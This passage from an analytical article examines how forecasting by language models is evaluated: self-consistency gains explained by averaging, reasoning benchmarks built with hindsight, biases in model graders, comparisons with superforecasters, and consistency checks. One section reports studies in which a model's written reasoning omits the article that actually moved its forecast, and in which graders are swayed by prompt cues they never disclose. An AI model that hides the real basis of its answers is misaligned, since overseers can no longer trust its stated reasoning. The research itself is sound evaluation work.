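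With eight datasets and four settings, each model family provides 32 comparisons. Adding up the wins that the study reports for each setting gives:

| Alternative | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 10 | 18 | 16 | 44 of 96 |
| Self-consistency | 21 | 21 | 20 | 62 of 96 |
| Self-correction | 12 | 15 | 19 | 46 of 96 |
| Reasoning model | 5 (o1-mini) | 8 (Flash Thinking) | 18 (DeepSeek-R1) | 31 of 96 |

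Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasting can benefit from reasoning and that self-consistency is the best current strategy. They also call DeepSeek-R1 the only effective reasoning model and attribute this to how DeepSeek trained it. But 18 wins out of 32 could easily happen by chance, so there may be no real advantage to explain.

The 62 wins for self-consistency are more convincing. If the comparisons were independent, luck alone would produce that many wins less than 1% of the time. They aren't fully independent, though, because all three families forecast the same outcomes. The researchers ran each experiment three times, which shows how much a model's answers vary but not whether other months would have given a different result.

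Counting wins also leaves out the size of the losses. On six-month energy forecasts with text, GPT-4o's squared error was 0.365 when it answered directly and 33.7 with self-consistency. DeepSeek-V3's error rose from 0.414 to 94.3 on traffic forecasts without text.

Some of the reasoning models may hardly have reasoned about the data. On the economic data without text, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had exactly the same error, 0.583 for three months and 0.359 for six, with almost no variation between runs. Two models from different companies would be unlikely to match so closely unless both gave the same simple forecast, such as repeating the last value.

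### Reasoning or averaging?

Combining several answers can reduce error even if no individual answer improves. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an outbreak, and the correct forecast will turn out to be 2,500 if it happens and 1,000 if it doesn't. A model generates each answer by sampling one of these outcomes at its true probability, so 90% of its answers are 1,000 and 10% are 2,500. The expected squared error of a single answer is 405,000, twice the irreducible error, because both the outcome and the answer vary.

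The median of many such answers is 1,000, which has an expected squared error of 225,000. That is 44% lower than for a single answer, although the model was given no new facts and did no extra reasoning. The mean would approach 1,150 and have half the expected squared error of a single answer.

In ReC4TS, Liu and colleagues took the median of repeated samples from Chronos and Moirai, two numerical forecasting models that write no reasoning. Squared error fell by 20% to 50% and levelled off at about 32 samples. They treat each sample as a "reasoning path" and present the result as promising evidence for forecasting with reasoning, but averaging alone would produce a drop of about this size.

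The language models' results also suggest that the improvement came from averaging. A single answer with step-by-step reasoning beat a direct answer in only 44 of 96 comparisons, so reasoning by itself didn't help. The improvement appeared when the researchers combined several reasoned answers.

ReC4TS's main results compare self-consistency, which combines several forecasts made with reasoning, only with uncombined direct forecasts, so they can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of combining. A better test would combine the same number of direct forecasts. If the combined forecasts made with reasoning were still more accurate, the reasoning would be helping.

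### Passing the reasoning to a forecasting model

In more recent systems, a language model does the reasoning and a specialised forecasting model produces the numbers. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects the language model Qwen3.5-9B to the forecasting model Chronos-2. The language model reads the series and a description of an event, reasons about them and writes an instruction, for example that solar output will stay well below its usual peak. Chronos-2 then makes a forecast that takes the reasoning and the instruction into account.

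The 5,067 forecasting examples used to train and test the system covered solar power, electricity demand, traffic, finance and drought. The system's average CRPS was 0.116, about 6% lower than that of a version trained the same way but without written reasoning. Chronos-2 alone, trained on the same series but unable to read the text, scored 0.129.

A 6% benefit is modest for this kind of system. It corresponds to about 0.007 in CRPS. Replacing the language model with a smaller one (4 billion parameters) worsened CRPS by almost as much (0.006), and changing the connection between the two models worsened it by 0.010 to 0.018.

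Zhang and colleagues also replaced the event description with one from another example or with an uninformative placeholder. Average error rose in both cases. In one example they detail, solar output in part of Germany fell after three days with peaks of about 2,500 to 2,700 megawatts. The correct description forecast a mix of sun and clouds, with light showers late in the afternoon.

| Version | Forecast peak (megawatts) |
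|---|---|
| Correct weather, with reasoning | 1,144 |
| Correct weather, trained without reasoning | 820 |
| Another day's weather | 1,758 |
| Uninformative text | 2,414 |
| Actual peak | 1,090 |

Most of the improvement in this case came from knowing the weather. The version without reasoning also predicted a much lower peak, but its prediction was too low.

In another published case, the system read mixed news about bitcoin and correctly predicted a rise from about 7,600 dollars to over 8,400. The version without reasoning predicted almost no change. But the news came from shortly before bitcoin's 2020 "halving", a scheduled cut in the supply of new coins, years before Qwen3.5's training, so the model may have learned what the price did next.

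Claude Sonnet 4.6 had access to the future values when it wrote the reasoning for the training examples, although it was instructed not to quote any. TimeOmni-o1 isn't given the future values when it is tested, so this isn't direct leakage. But the written reasoning gave it extra hints during training about which way each series went and why, and the version without reasoning didn't get these hints. Some of the 6% may therefore come from better training material and not from reasoning at the time of the forecast.

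### Does the forecast follow the reasoning?

A model could write sensible reasoning that has no effect on its forecast. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues edited the instruction's description of the peak's size, using five phrases that ranged from "only a small fraction" of the usual high to "well above" it. The forecast peak was higher for the highest phrase than for the lowest in 97% of examples, compared with 50% expected by chance.

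*Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar test on two electrical-transformer datasets and one wind dataset. Error rose when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning about a different series, and when they reversed its conclusions, for example from a rising trend to a falling one. Error was also higher for a version of the model that wasn't rewarded for reasoning during training.

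The edits show that these forecasts depend on the written reasoning, but not that the reasoning improves them, because any model that follows its own text will do worse after someone adds mistakes to that text. Only the comparison with a version that doesn't reason tests for improvement directly.

### Subtracting the irreducible error

Lin and colleagues' method of calculating the irreducible error of artificial series would also work for language models that receive text. It would show how much of the error left after adding a fact was avoidable. Suppose a series follows the rule

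next value = 0.5 × current value + 2 × switch + noise

The switch is 0 or 1 with equal chance at each step, and the noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. A forecaster who knows the rule and the next position of the switch is uncertain only about the noise, so the irreducible squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. If the forecaster knows only the rule, the variance of 2 × switch, which is 1, raises the irreducible squared error to 1.01.

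In a forecast two steps ahead, half of the first step's noise carries over into the second. If the forecaster knows both switch positions, the irreducible error is 0.01 + 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0125. The same method works for any number of steps.

Now suppose a language model's average squared error one step ahead is 1.06 without the switch position and 0.21 with it. The total error has dropped by 80%, which looks like excellent use of the fact. Subtracting the irreducible error tells a different story:

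| | Total error | Irreducible | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch position unknown | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| Switch position known | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The avoidable error has quadrupled because the fact made an accurate forecast possible and the model used only part of it. An evaluator who looked only at the total error would miss this increase.

The three simulated tasks in *Context is Key* follow a known rule with added noise of scale 0.1, but Williams and colleagues score them with RCRPS like the other tasks and don't subtract the error that the noise makes unavoidable. The artificial series in *TSFM Meets LLM*, which covers 1,100 days and has sudden shocks described in text, would also suit the purpose.

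Simulations make bad forecasts easier to recognise as well as to measure. *The Forecast Critic* (2025), which tests whether language models can spot poor forecasts, starts with artificial series because people may disagree about what a good forecast of real data looks like.

However, simulated series are usually much simpler than real ones. Their rules stay fixed, and the text may state them outright, as in the simulated tasks of Context is Key. A model that does well on these series has shown it can apply a statistical formula. Predicting hospital admissions also requires judging which facts matter and how people will behave, and nobody can write down the true rule for that.

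## Can the reasoning be graded separately from the outcome?

Evaluators can grade a model's written reasoning as well as its forecast, but they haven't yet fully separated the two grades. Two benchmarks from 2026 try to separate them by comparing the model's reasoning with a reference explanation. Both use the outcome to build the reference, so a sensible forecaster can lose marks for not foreseeing a surprise.

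### Making a reference explanation

A forecasting dataset contains the correct numbers but no correct explanation, so *TFRBench*, from Google and the University of Kentucky, uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write one for each stretch of data. Its ten datasets cover energy, sales, web and cloud services, transport and share prices. In most, the forecaster sees 96 time steps and must predict the next 96.

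Several copies of the model, called agents, divide the work:

1. A search agent looks for events such as holidays and storms, both in the period the forecaster can see and in the forecast period.
2. A reasoning agent writes down assumptions about the trend, the seasonal pattern and the effects of these events.
3. The search agent checks the assumptions on the web, and the reasoning agent corrects any that were wrong.
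4. The reasoning agent writes several alternative explanations.
5. A forecasting agent turns each explanation, together with the past data, into numbers. It doesn't see the actual values.
6. A program calculates each forecast's error, and a verifying agent scores the explanation from 1 to 5.
7. If the best forecast doesn't beat a naive baseline that repeats the last seasonal cycle, the verifying agent suggests changes and the process starts again, for up to three rounds in all.

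An explanation can become a reference only if its forecast beats the baseline (a MASE below 1) and the verifying agent scores it at least 4. These two conditions overlap a lot because the agent is told the forecast's error and instructed to give low scores when it is high. Of 103,660 candidate explanations, 83.9% failed.

To test another model, the researchers have it write its own reasoning and forecast from the past data. Gemini 3 Pro then compares the result with the reference and grades it from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

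| Criterion | What earns a 1 | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain relevance | Wrong terminology and senseless logic | Expert knowledge that matches the reference |
| Forecasting correctness | Missing the trend or seasonal pattern entirely | Getting the trend, seasonal pattern and turning points exactly right |
| Event relevance | Citing events that never happened | Explaining accurately and in detail what an event did to the data |
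| Logic-to-number consistency | Text and numbers that contradict each other | Numbers that follow precisely from the text |

The last criterion would have caught the earlier case in which a model argued that a computer was a laptop and then answered "Desktop".

### What the rise from 40.2% to 56.6% measures

*TFRBench* reports that accuracy rises from about 40.2% to 56.6% when models receive the reference explanations. Accuracy here is the share of forecasts that beat the seasonal baseline, averaged over the ten datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the errors were.

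According to the published sample counts, the 56.6% is the share of samples that have a reference, averaged over all ten datasets. The share also matches the reported success rate with reasoning on individual datasets. For example, 193 of 274 samples in the solar data have a reference, which is 70.4%, the same as the reported rate. For pasta sales at an Italian grocery shop, 1,076 of 1,370 samples have one, which matches the reported 78.5%.

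The higher figure therefore seems to be the share of samples for which the process found at least one explanation that worked. The process had between ten and eleven attempts per sample on average, and it used the actual values to decide whether any had succeeded. The 40.2% is for direct forecasts, apparently without this kind of selection.

Repeated attempts can raise a success rate a lot even if the explanations are useless. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of beating the baseline, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. Attempts on the same data resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller. A fair comparison would still pick the best of ten direct forecasts as well.

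The researchers argue that feedback corrects mistakes, because success on the solar data rose from 39.1% after one round to 70.4% after three and 88.0% after six. They expect guessing would have made the rate fluctuate or level off early. But a cumulative success rate can't fall, even if the later attempts are poor. Six independent rounds, each with a 39.1% chance of success, would have reached 95%.

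### Whether the grades measure reasoning

Models with higher grades for reasoning also made forecasts with lower error. *TFRBench* interprets this as evidence that good reasoning leads to good forecasts. However, the grader's prompt includes the actual future values. To grade "forecasting correctness", the grader has to compare the model's account of the trend with what happened, so part of the link is built in. *TFRBench* also acknowledges that more capable models tend to improve on both measures at once. A more informative test would hide the actual values from the grader, leave out that criterion and check whether the link remains.

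In forecasts of Amazon's share price, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.0 for consistency between text and numbers, but only 1.8 for forecasting correctness, which depends on the outcome. The consistency grade comes closest to measuring reasoning alone, because it requires only the model's text and forecast. The low correctness grade could reflect poor reasoning, but even a very good analyst can't reliably predict a share price's turning points over the next seven days.

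The reference can also contain events that the model could not have known about. One published reference for solar power in Alabama cuts output to between 10% and 30% of normal on 7 and 8 April 2006 because of a tornado outbreak. The outbreak falls in the forecast period, and the model sees only earlier data. The model may reason well about spring weather and still get a low grade for event relevance.

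Beating the baseline doesn't show that a reference gives the right causes either. A published reference for the Italian pasta data predicts panic buying before a tornado outbreak in the United States, and extra demand for pasta salad around Memorial Day and Independence Day. The forecast presumably succeeded because it also continued the shop's strong weekly pattern. A model that sensibly ignored American holidays could lose marks for differing from this reference.

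The researchers defend the use of future events by arguing that a reference without them would have to treat their effects as noise. They describe the references as an upper bound. To test whether the extra information gave the references an unfair advantage, they told the models about the future events in 100 cases. This hardly changed the average error (from 1.78 to 1.76) or the average grade (from 3.08 to 3.11).

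This is good evidence that the low grades weren't mainly due to the models not knowing the events. The researchers conclude that the models reason poorly even when they have the relevant events. But many of the events may not have been relevant, like the tornadoes in the pasta example, in which case a better reasoner wouldn't have gained much from them.

Three human experts also graded 20 samples without knowing the errors or the verifying agent's scores. Their grades correlated with the agent's scores at 0.70, although with only 20 samples the 95% interval is about 0.37 to 0.87. The experts graded references higher than discarded explanations on all four criteria. The gap was largest for forecasting correctness (3.88 against 2.72) and smallest for consistency between text and numbers (4.07 against 3.78). So the process selected explanations that the experts also preferred, but mainly for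 how well they described the trend and seasonal pattern.

### Scoring the answer, the sources and the causes

*WorldReasoner*, from the University of Cambridge, gives each forecast three separate scores. It has 345 resolved questions about events such as elections and product launches. The model receives a simulated date, usually halfway through the period when people could have made the forecast, and can search only articles from before that date. To limit leakage from training data, the main results exclude questions that opened before a model's training cutoff.

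The model submits an answer, a probability and its sources. In some settings it also draws a causal graph, which is a set of dated events with arrows from causes to effects. The three main scores are:

- accuracy
- source precision, the share of the model's sources that are also in the reference collection
- key-event recall, the share of the five most important reference events that are also in the model's graph

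For an event to count, its description has to resemble the one in the reference and its date has to be within seven days.

Language-model agents build the references after each question has resolved. One agent collects articles and explains how the outcome came about. Another turns the explanation into a graph and rates each event's impact on the outcome and its own confidence in that rating. The five events that score highest when impact is multiplied by confidence become the key events.

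The researchers tested six models on 120 of the questions, which left 525 combinations of model and question after the exclusions:

| What the model could use | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 58.7% | – | – |
| Its own knowledge and a causal graph | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and a causal graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
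| Search up to the day before the outcome, and a causal graph | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| The live web and a causal graph | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

Searching improved accuracy by 10 points. Adding a causal graph to the search lowered accuracy by 4 points, though this drop may be due to chance. Key-event recall was 9.8%, so the models found an average of about 0.5 out of five key events per question.

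The three scores measure different things. With search and a causal graph, the models' correct forecasts had higher source precision than their incorrect ones (62.6% against 48.0%), but only slightly higher key-event recall (10.8% against 8.0%). With search alone, source precision was almost the same for both. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss these differences.

### Key events chosen in hindsight

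The reasoning score in *WorldReasoner* isn't independent of the outcome, because key events can happen after the simulated date. Suppose a model has to forecast influenza admissions from a simulated date of 10 December, and the reference lists "new strain spreads rapidly" on 20 December as a key event. To get credit for it, the model would have to include that event in its graph and date it to within a week.

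In the earlier outbreak example, a forecaster who gives an outbreak its true chance of 10% and builds a graph around the more likely calm week gets no credit if the outbreak happens. A forecaster who predicted the outbreak on a hunch could get full marks. Such hunches would usually be wrong over many questions, but on a single question the forecaster with worse reasoning can score higher.

But unforeseeable events don't fully explain the low recall. When the models could look up what had happened on the live web, they got 88.8% of the answers right, but their graphs still contained only 10.5% of the key events.

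Strict matching accounts for part of the low recall. When the researchers used a method that recognises paraphrases, recall with search and a causal graph rose from 9.8% to 14.2%. The rest may come from reasonable disagreement about which five events mattered most. Evaluators could measure that disagreement by having a second, independent set of agents rebuild the references. If the two sets of references shared only a third of their key events, a recall of 14% would be much better than it seems.

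The researchers treat the references as imperfect. They call their reasoning scores "structured alignment with hindsight" and had people check 492 of the events. The checkers accepted 68%, rejected 23% for factual errors such as a wrong date, and left the rest unresolved. They didn't check every causal link or the impact ratings used to decide which events count as key.

The researchers also compared the references with Polymarket prices. In 75% of the 81 questions they could compare, the events pushed towards the same answer as the overall price change. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because prices move towards the outcome as it becomes known and the references are meant to explain that outcome. A stricter test compares each event with the price change around it. On that test the agreement was 60%, compared with about 50% by chance.

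### Language models as graders

Both benchmarks use language models to judge the quality of reasoning, and these judgments have known biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes graders that favour longer answers, or that overlook errors in the reasoning and score only whether the final result is correct. The second bias is particularly harmful here, because a grader that is given the outcome may give a high grade to a bad argument that happened to lead to the right forecast.

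A grader can also give too much weight to something in its prompt. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a grader checked a database and confirmed that another program had correctly copied all 200 rows. The grader still gave the program a failing grade because a false note in the prompt, presented as an expert's assessment, suggested there was a problem.

A grader's explanation may not reveal what influenced the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels giving an answer's date or author changed many verdicts, but graders rarely mentioned these labels in their justifications.

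Stronger graders reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest grader changed 32% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places, and even one of the strongest changed 14.7%. A majority vote among several graders helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes.

Agreement between graders is limited evidence that they are right. *TFRBench* found a rank correlation of 0.84 between Gemini 3 Pro's total grades and Claude 4.5's, which makes it unlikely that the results depend on one company's model. But if both graders saw the actual values, both could have favoured explanations that turned out to be right.

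Comparisons with human graders are more useful. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, used a language model to grade reasoning on five criteria, including the choice of sources and the treatment of uncertainty. People graded 170 of the same predictions with the same instructions, and their scores differed from the model's by less than half a point out of 4 on average. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.95 points on combining evidence, well above that average difference, but by only 0.12 on the use of sources.

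### The written reasoning may not have produced the forecast

Even a perfect grader can judge only the written reasoning, and the model may have reached its forecast in some other way. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this on two fairly small models trained for forecasting. They gave the smaller one questions with news articles, then removed one article at a time.

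In 460 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between repeated runs of the same prompt. In those cases, the model might have relied on the article without showing it in the written reasoning. Some of the 107 cases may be due to chance, because each probability was an average of only three answers.

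When the researchers added a misleading article instead, the model's written reasoning revealed the article's influence much more often. The model followed the article and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and followed it without mentioning it on 2.5%.

Sarfati and colleagues also made the larger model answer without writing any reasoning. On 67% of the questions, this answer matched the one it gave most often when it reasoned first. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. They conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins.

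The written reasoning may still be correct. An experienced cardiologist may recognise atrial fibrillation at a glance and then correctly list the signs. But a grader can't assume the model worked through the written steps to find its answer.

Studies outside forecasting also found that the faithfulness of models' written reasoning varies a lot. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 open models in which measured faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) found cases in which plausible written steps had almost no influence on the answer. According to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), models don't always mention the concepts that most affect their answers.

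Some forecasting systems are designed to produce their numbers without reading the written explanation. *STRIDE* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that several of the *TFRBench* researchers built later, which learned from explanations made with the same method. A small language model reads the past data and writes an explanation, and a separate forecasting model produces the numbers using the language model's internal activity rather than the finished explanation.

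On most of the datasets, this system forecast better than Chronos-2 alone, and its explanations usually got the highest grades. But a high grade doesn't show that the argument in the explanation led to the forecast, though the explanation may still be useful to readers.

The reference explanations have less of this weakness, because a separate agent had to turn each one into numbers. The tests described earlier also show that written reasoning can affect a forecast, since the forecast changed when researchers edited a model's reasoning. Evaluators need to check whether it does in each system.

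### Grading without knowing the outcome

Research on human forecasters shows that a grade for reasoning can be informative even if the grader never sees the outcome. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 55,463 forecasts, each with a written explanation, from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o read each forecast and its explanation, then gave a score from 0 to 2 for each of 60 patterns, such as using statistics on similar past events or being too confident. A statistical model combined these scores into one grade.

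The grade correlated 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The second correlation is higher partly because luck averages out over many questions. The grade was better at identifying weak explanations than at separating good ones from the best.

On the forecasts that people also rated, their ratings correlated less with the accuracy of single forecasts (0.07) than the grade did (0.23). People rated longer explanations higher, although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of a single forecast.

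To check whether GPT-4o had learned the outcomes in training, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same method to forecasts collected after its training cutoff. The correlations were only slightly lower, at 0.16 and 0.46, so memory probably doesn't explain the main result.

Checking reasoning against a list of good habits may work less well for language models, which can learn to produce the right phrases. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, trained a model by rewarding accurate probabilities, then used an automated checklist to see how its reasoning had changed. The share of explanations that started from a base rate rose from 9% to 50%, and the forecasts improved a lot. But the checklist records only whether a habit is present, so a model could cite the wrong base rate and still receive credit.

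To grade reasoning only on what was knowable at the time, evaluators would have to save the evidence and write the marking scheme before the outcome was known. For the influenza forecast, experts could have listed on 10 December what a good explanation should cover, such as the latest counts, how quickly admissions had grown in earlier seasons and any signs of a new strain. Graders should then credit a well-supported estimate of the chance of a surge, whether or not the surge came.

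The grader must not have seen the outcome either, in its prompt or its training data, so it is safest to grade the explanation before the question resolves. Evaluators should also change or remove important evidence and check that the forecast and the explanation both change sensibly.

Outcomes would still be useful for testing the marking scheme. Once many questions have resolved, evaluators can check, as Karvetski and colleagues did, whether explanations with higher grades came with better forecasts. This check doesn't change any individual grade.

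The main drawback is cost. A *TFRBench* reference costs about $4.53 to generate, while a panel of experts would need to study each question and agree on what matters. They may not, because before an outcome is known, good forecasters often disagree about which evidence is important.

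## Can comparing forecasters on the same questions separate skill from luck?

Comparing several forecasters' errors on the same questions takes less work than grading explanations. They all face the same surprises, so the comparison works even when nobody knows how much of the error was unavoidable. With enough independent questions, it can show which forecaster is more accurate, but not whether that forecaster reasons better.

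### Why shared questions help

In the outbreak example, Forecaster A predicts 1,150 admissions every week and B predicts 1,000. The irreducible error is the same for both, so it cancels when an evaluator subtracts A's expected squared error from B's. Only their squared distances from the best forecast, m, remain:

expected difference = (f_B − m)² − (f_A − m)² = 22,500

An evaluator can estimate this difference from the results without knowing m or the irreducible error. But luck still affects each week's result:

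| | A's squared error | B's squared error | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outbreak (90% of weeks) | 22,500 | 0 | −22,500 |
| Outbreak (10% of weeks) | 1,822,500 | 2,250,000 | 427,500 |
| Mean | 202,500 | 225,000 | 22,500 |
| Standard deviation | 540,000 | 675,000 | 135,000 |

Over n independent weeks, the average difference has a standard error of 135,000/√n. For the expected difference to equal two standard errors,

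22,500 = 2 × 135,000/√n, so n = 144

If A and B forecast different weeks, their luck no longer cancels, and the standard deviation becomes √(540,000² + 675,000²), or about 864,000. Each forecaster then needs about 5,900 weeks, 41 times as many as when they forecast the same weeks.

With 144 shared weeks, there is still only about a 50% chance that the difference will be statistically significant. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 280 weeks. Over a single 30-week influenza season, B would have the lower total error about 18% of the time.

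Counting wins would be worse than useless here, because B beats A in 90% of weeks.

### When one shock hits many series

These calculations assume independent cases, but one national outbreak can hit many regions in the same week. Suppose the differences between A's and B's errors in any two regions have a correlation of ρ. Then n regions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 52 places in FluSight are worth 52/26.5, or about two. A and B would need about 74 weeks of forecasts for all 52 places, more than 3,800 forecasts each, to match 144 independent cases. Even that assumes that the weeks are independent of each other, although real outbreaks last for several weeks. Adding more places would hardly help, because at this correlation no number of places is worth more than two cases per week.

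Sets of yes-or-no questions have the same problem. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the forecasting platform Metaculus usually deals with this by giving less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament.

Small samples make it hard to separate skill from luck even when outcomes are uncorrelated. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, reports that its 50-round evaluation has only marginal statistical power.

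### How ForecastBench compares people and models

Forecasters often haven't answered the same questions. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a person's average Brier score depends partly on which events they chose to forecast. ForecastBench has this problem because its superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, answered one set of questions in July 2024, while new models answer new questions.

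ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain how the benchmark adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of each question.

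For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's score. Suppose the market gives an event a 95% chance, a forecaster says 90%, and the event doesn't happen. Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecaster's 0.81 is poor, but the market's 0.9025 is worse, and the adjusted score is −0.0925. This is a paired comparison, since both forecasts are scored against the same unexpected outcome.

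For questions generated from data, the benchmark uses a statistical model in which

score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + remaining error

The model estimates all the effects together. If a third forecaster answered two sets of questions and did much worse on the second, the second set was probably harder. Comparisons through other forecasters are less reliable than direct ones, but for some pairs they are the only ones available. GPT-4.5, for example, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters.

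The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested the adjustment in simulations, according to Dominus. In those simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score.

Subtracting the market's Brier score from a forecaster's can still favour people who happened to get hard questions, because the market's score rises more on those questions than the average forecaster's does. Dominus found that when the market's score was higher by 0.1, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.067. When Dominus corrected for this, the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

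Published scores can also change when the forecasts haven't. The leaderboard adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to each adjusted score, then converts the result to the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. The superforecasters made no new forecasts between April and August 2026, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the average question got harder.

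### Have models caught up with superforecasters?

Several AI systems had probably reached the superforecasters' level by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. A test for a difference in overall accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so a difference at least as large as the observed one could easily arise by chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

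A small sample can produce a high p-value even when one forecaster is better than the other. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. Their adjusted score of −0.0173 has a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016, which includes Cassi's score of −0.0220.

Good Judgment fairly objects that the comparison is extrapolated rather than head-to-head. The institute also warns that the extrapolation gets less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

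Picking the best of many forecasters after the outcomes are known also makes luck look like skill. Of the 527 entries that Dominus compared with the market price, about 90 weren't clearly worse. If none of those had a real advantage, about two would still look significantly better by chance. The two that did were Cassi and the superforecasters.

They are still more likely to be skilled than this suggests, because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests. Tested on their own, they have p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, but these may be too low because the method resamples questions as if they were independent.

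### How Metaculus scores forecasters against each other

Metaculus has a team of professional forecasters and a team of AI bots answer identical questions. For each question, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

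Suppose an outbreak has a 10% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 1%. The first gains 230 points on the second if the outbreak happens and loses about 10 if it doesn't, an average gain of 14 points per question. That average gain would equal two standard errors after about 100 independent questions of this kind.

For larger groups, Metaculus uses the peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score (the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) and everyone else's. The peer scores on a question add up to zero, so if the outcome surprised everyone equally, everyone scores zero. But a mediocre forecaster can still score well against weak ones.

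These are the bot team's results against the professionals:

| Round | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the bots typically gave it about 41%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 49.9%.

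*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap between ten professionals and the ten best bots was too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about −6.5 to +6, so the two teams may be equally good, or either could have a modest lead that this sample was too small to detect. The improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is much too large to dismiss as luck.

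Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking the bots on about 200 questions that the professionals didn't answer and taking the top ten, according to Wilson's analysis of the spring round, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). Picking the bots that did best on the shared questions would have favoured those that had been lucky on them.

The spring round also shows why the size of each win matters. The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average difference in score was close to zero.

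In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so a good team result doesn't mean that the best bots match the best people individually. These individual rankings are less reliable than the team result, because the more forecasters there are to rank, the more likely it is that some will be in the wrong place by chance.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

Evaluators can also look for errors without waiting for outcomes. If a forecaster gives an outbreak a 10% chance and "no outbreak" an 80% chance, at least one number is wrong, and bad luck can't be the reason.

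In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned this idea into an automatic test. They took 242 questions from forecasting sites and generated another 1,000 from news articles. They then used GPT-4o to write questions logically related to these, and each forecaster answered every question separately.

They used ten checks, including:

- negation, in which the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%
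- paraphrase, in which two wordings of the same question must get the same probability
- consequence, in which an event can't be more likely than something that necessarily follows from it
- conditional probability, in which the chance of P times the chance of Q given P must equal the chance of both

Suppose a laboratory warning has a 20% chance of appearing, and an outbreak follows half of all warnings. The chance of a warning followed by an outbreak is then 10%. A forecaster who agrees with the first two numbers but puts the chance of a warning followed by an outbreak at 25% has made a mistake.

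To measure how serious an inconsistency is, the researchers calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero when p + q = 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing a check. For 10% and 80%, it is about 0.02, although each pair's sum is 10 points away from 100%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, where a difference of a few points matters more.

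Measuring the size of each inconsistency also avoids failing a model for trivial variation, such as a forecast of 48% in one run and 50% in the next.

### How well consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka and colleagues compared inconsistency with Brier scores across forecasters built on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The table gives the overall result and four of the ten checks:

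| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
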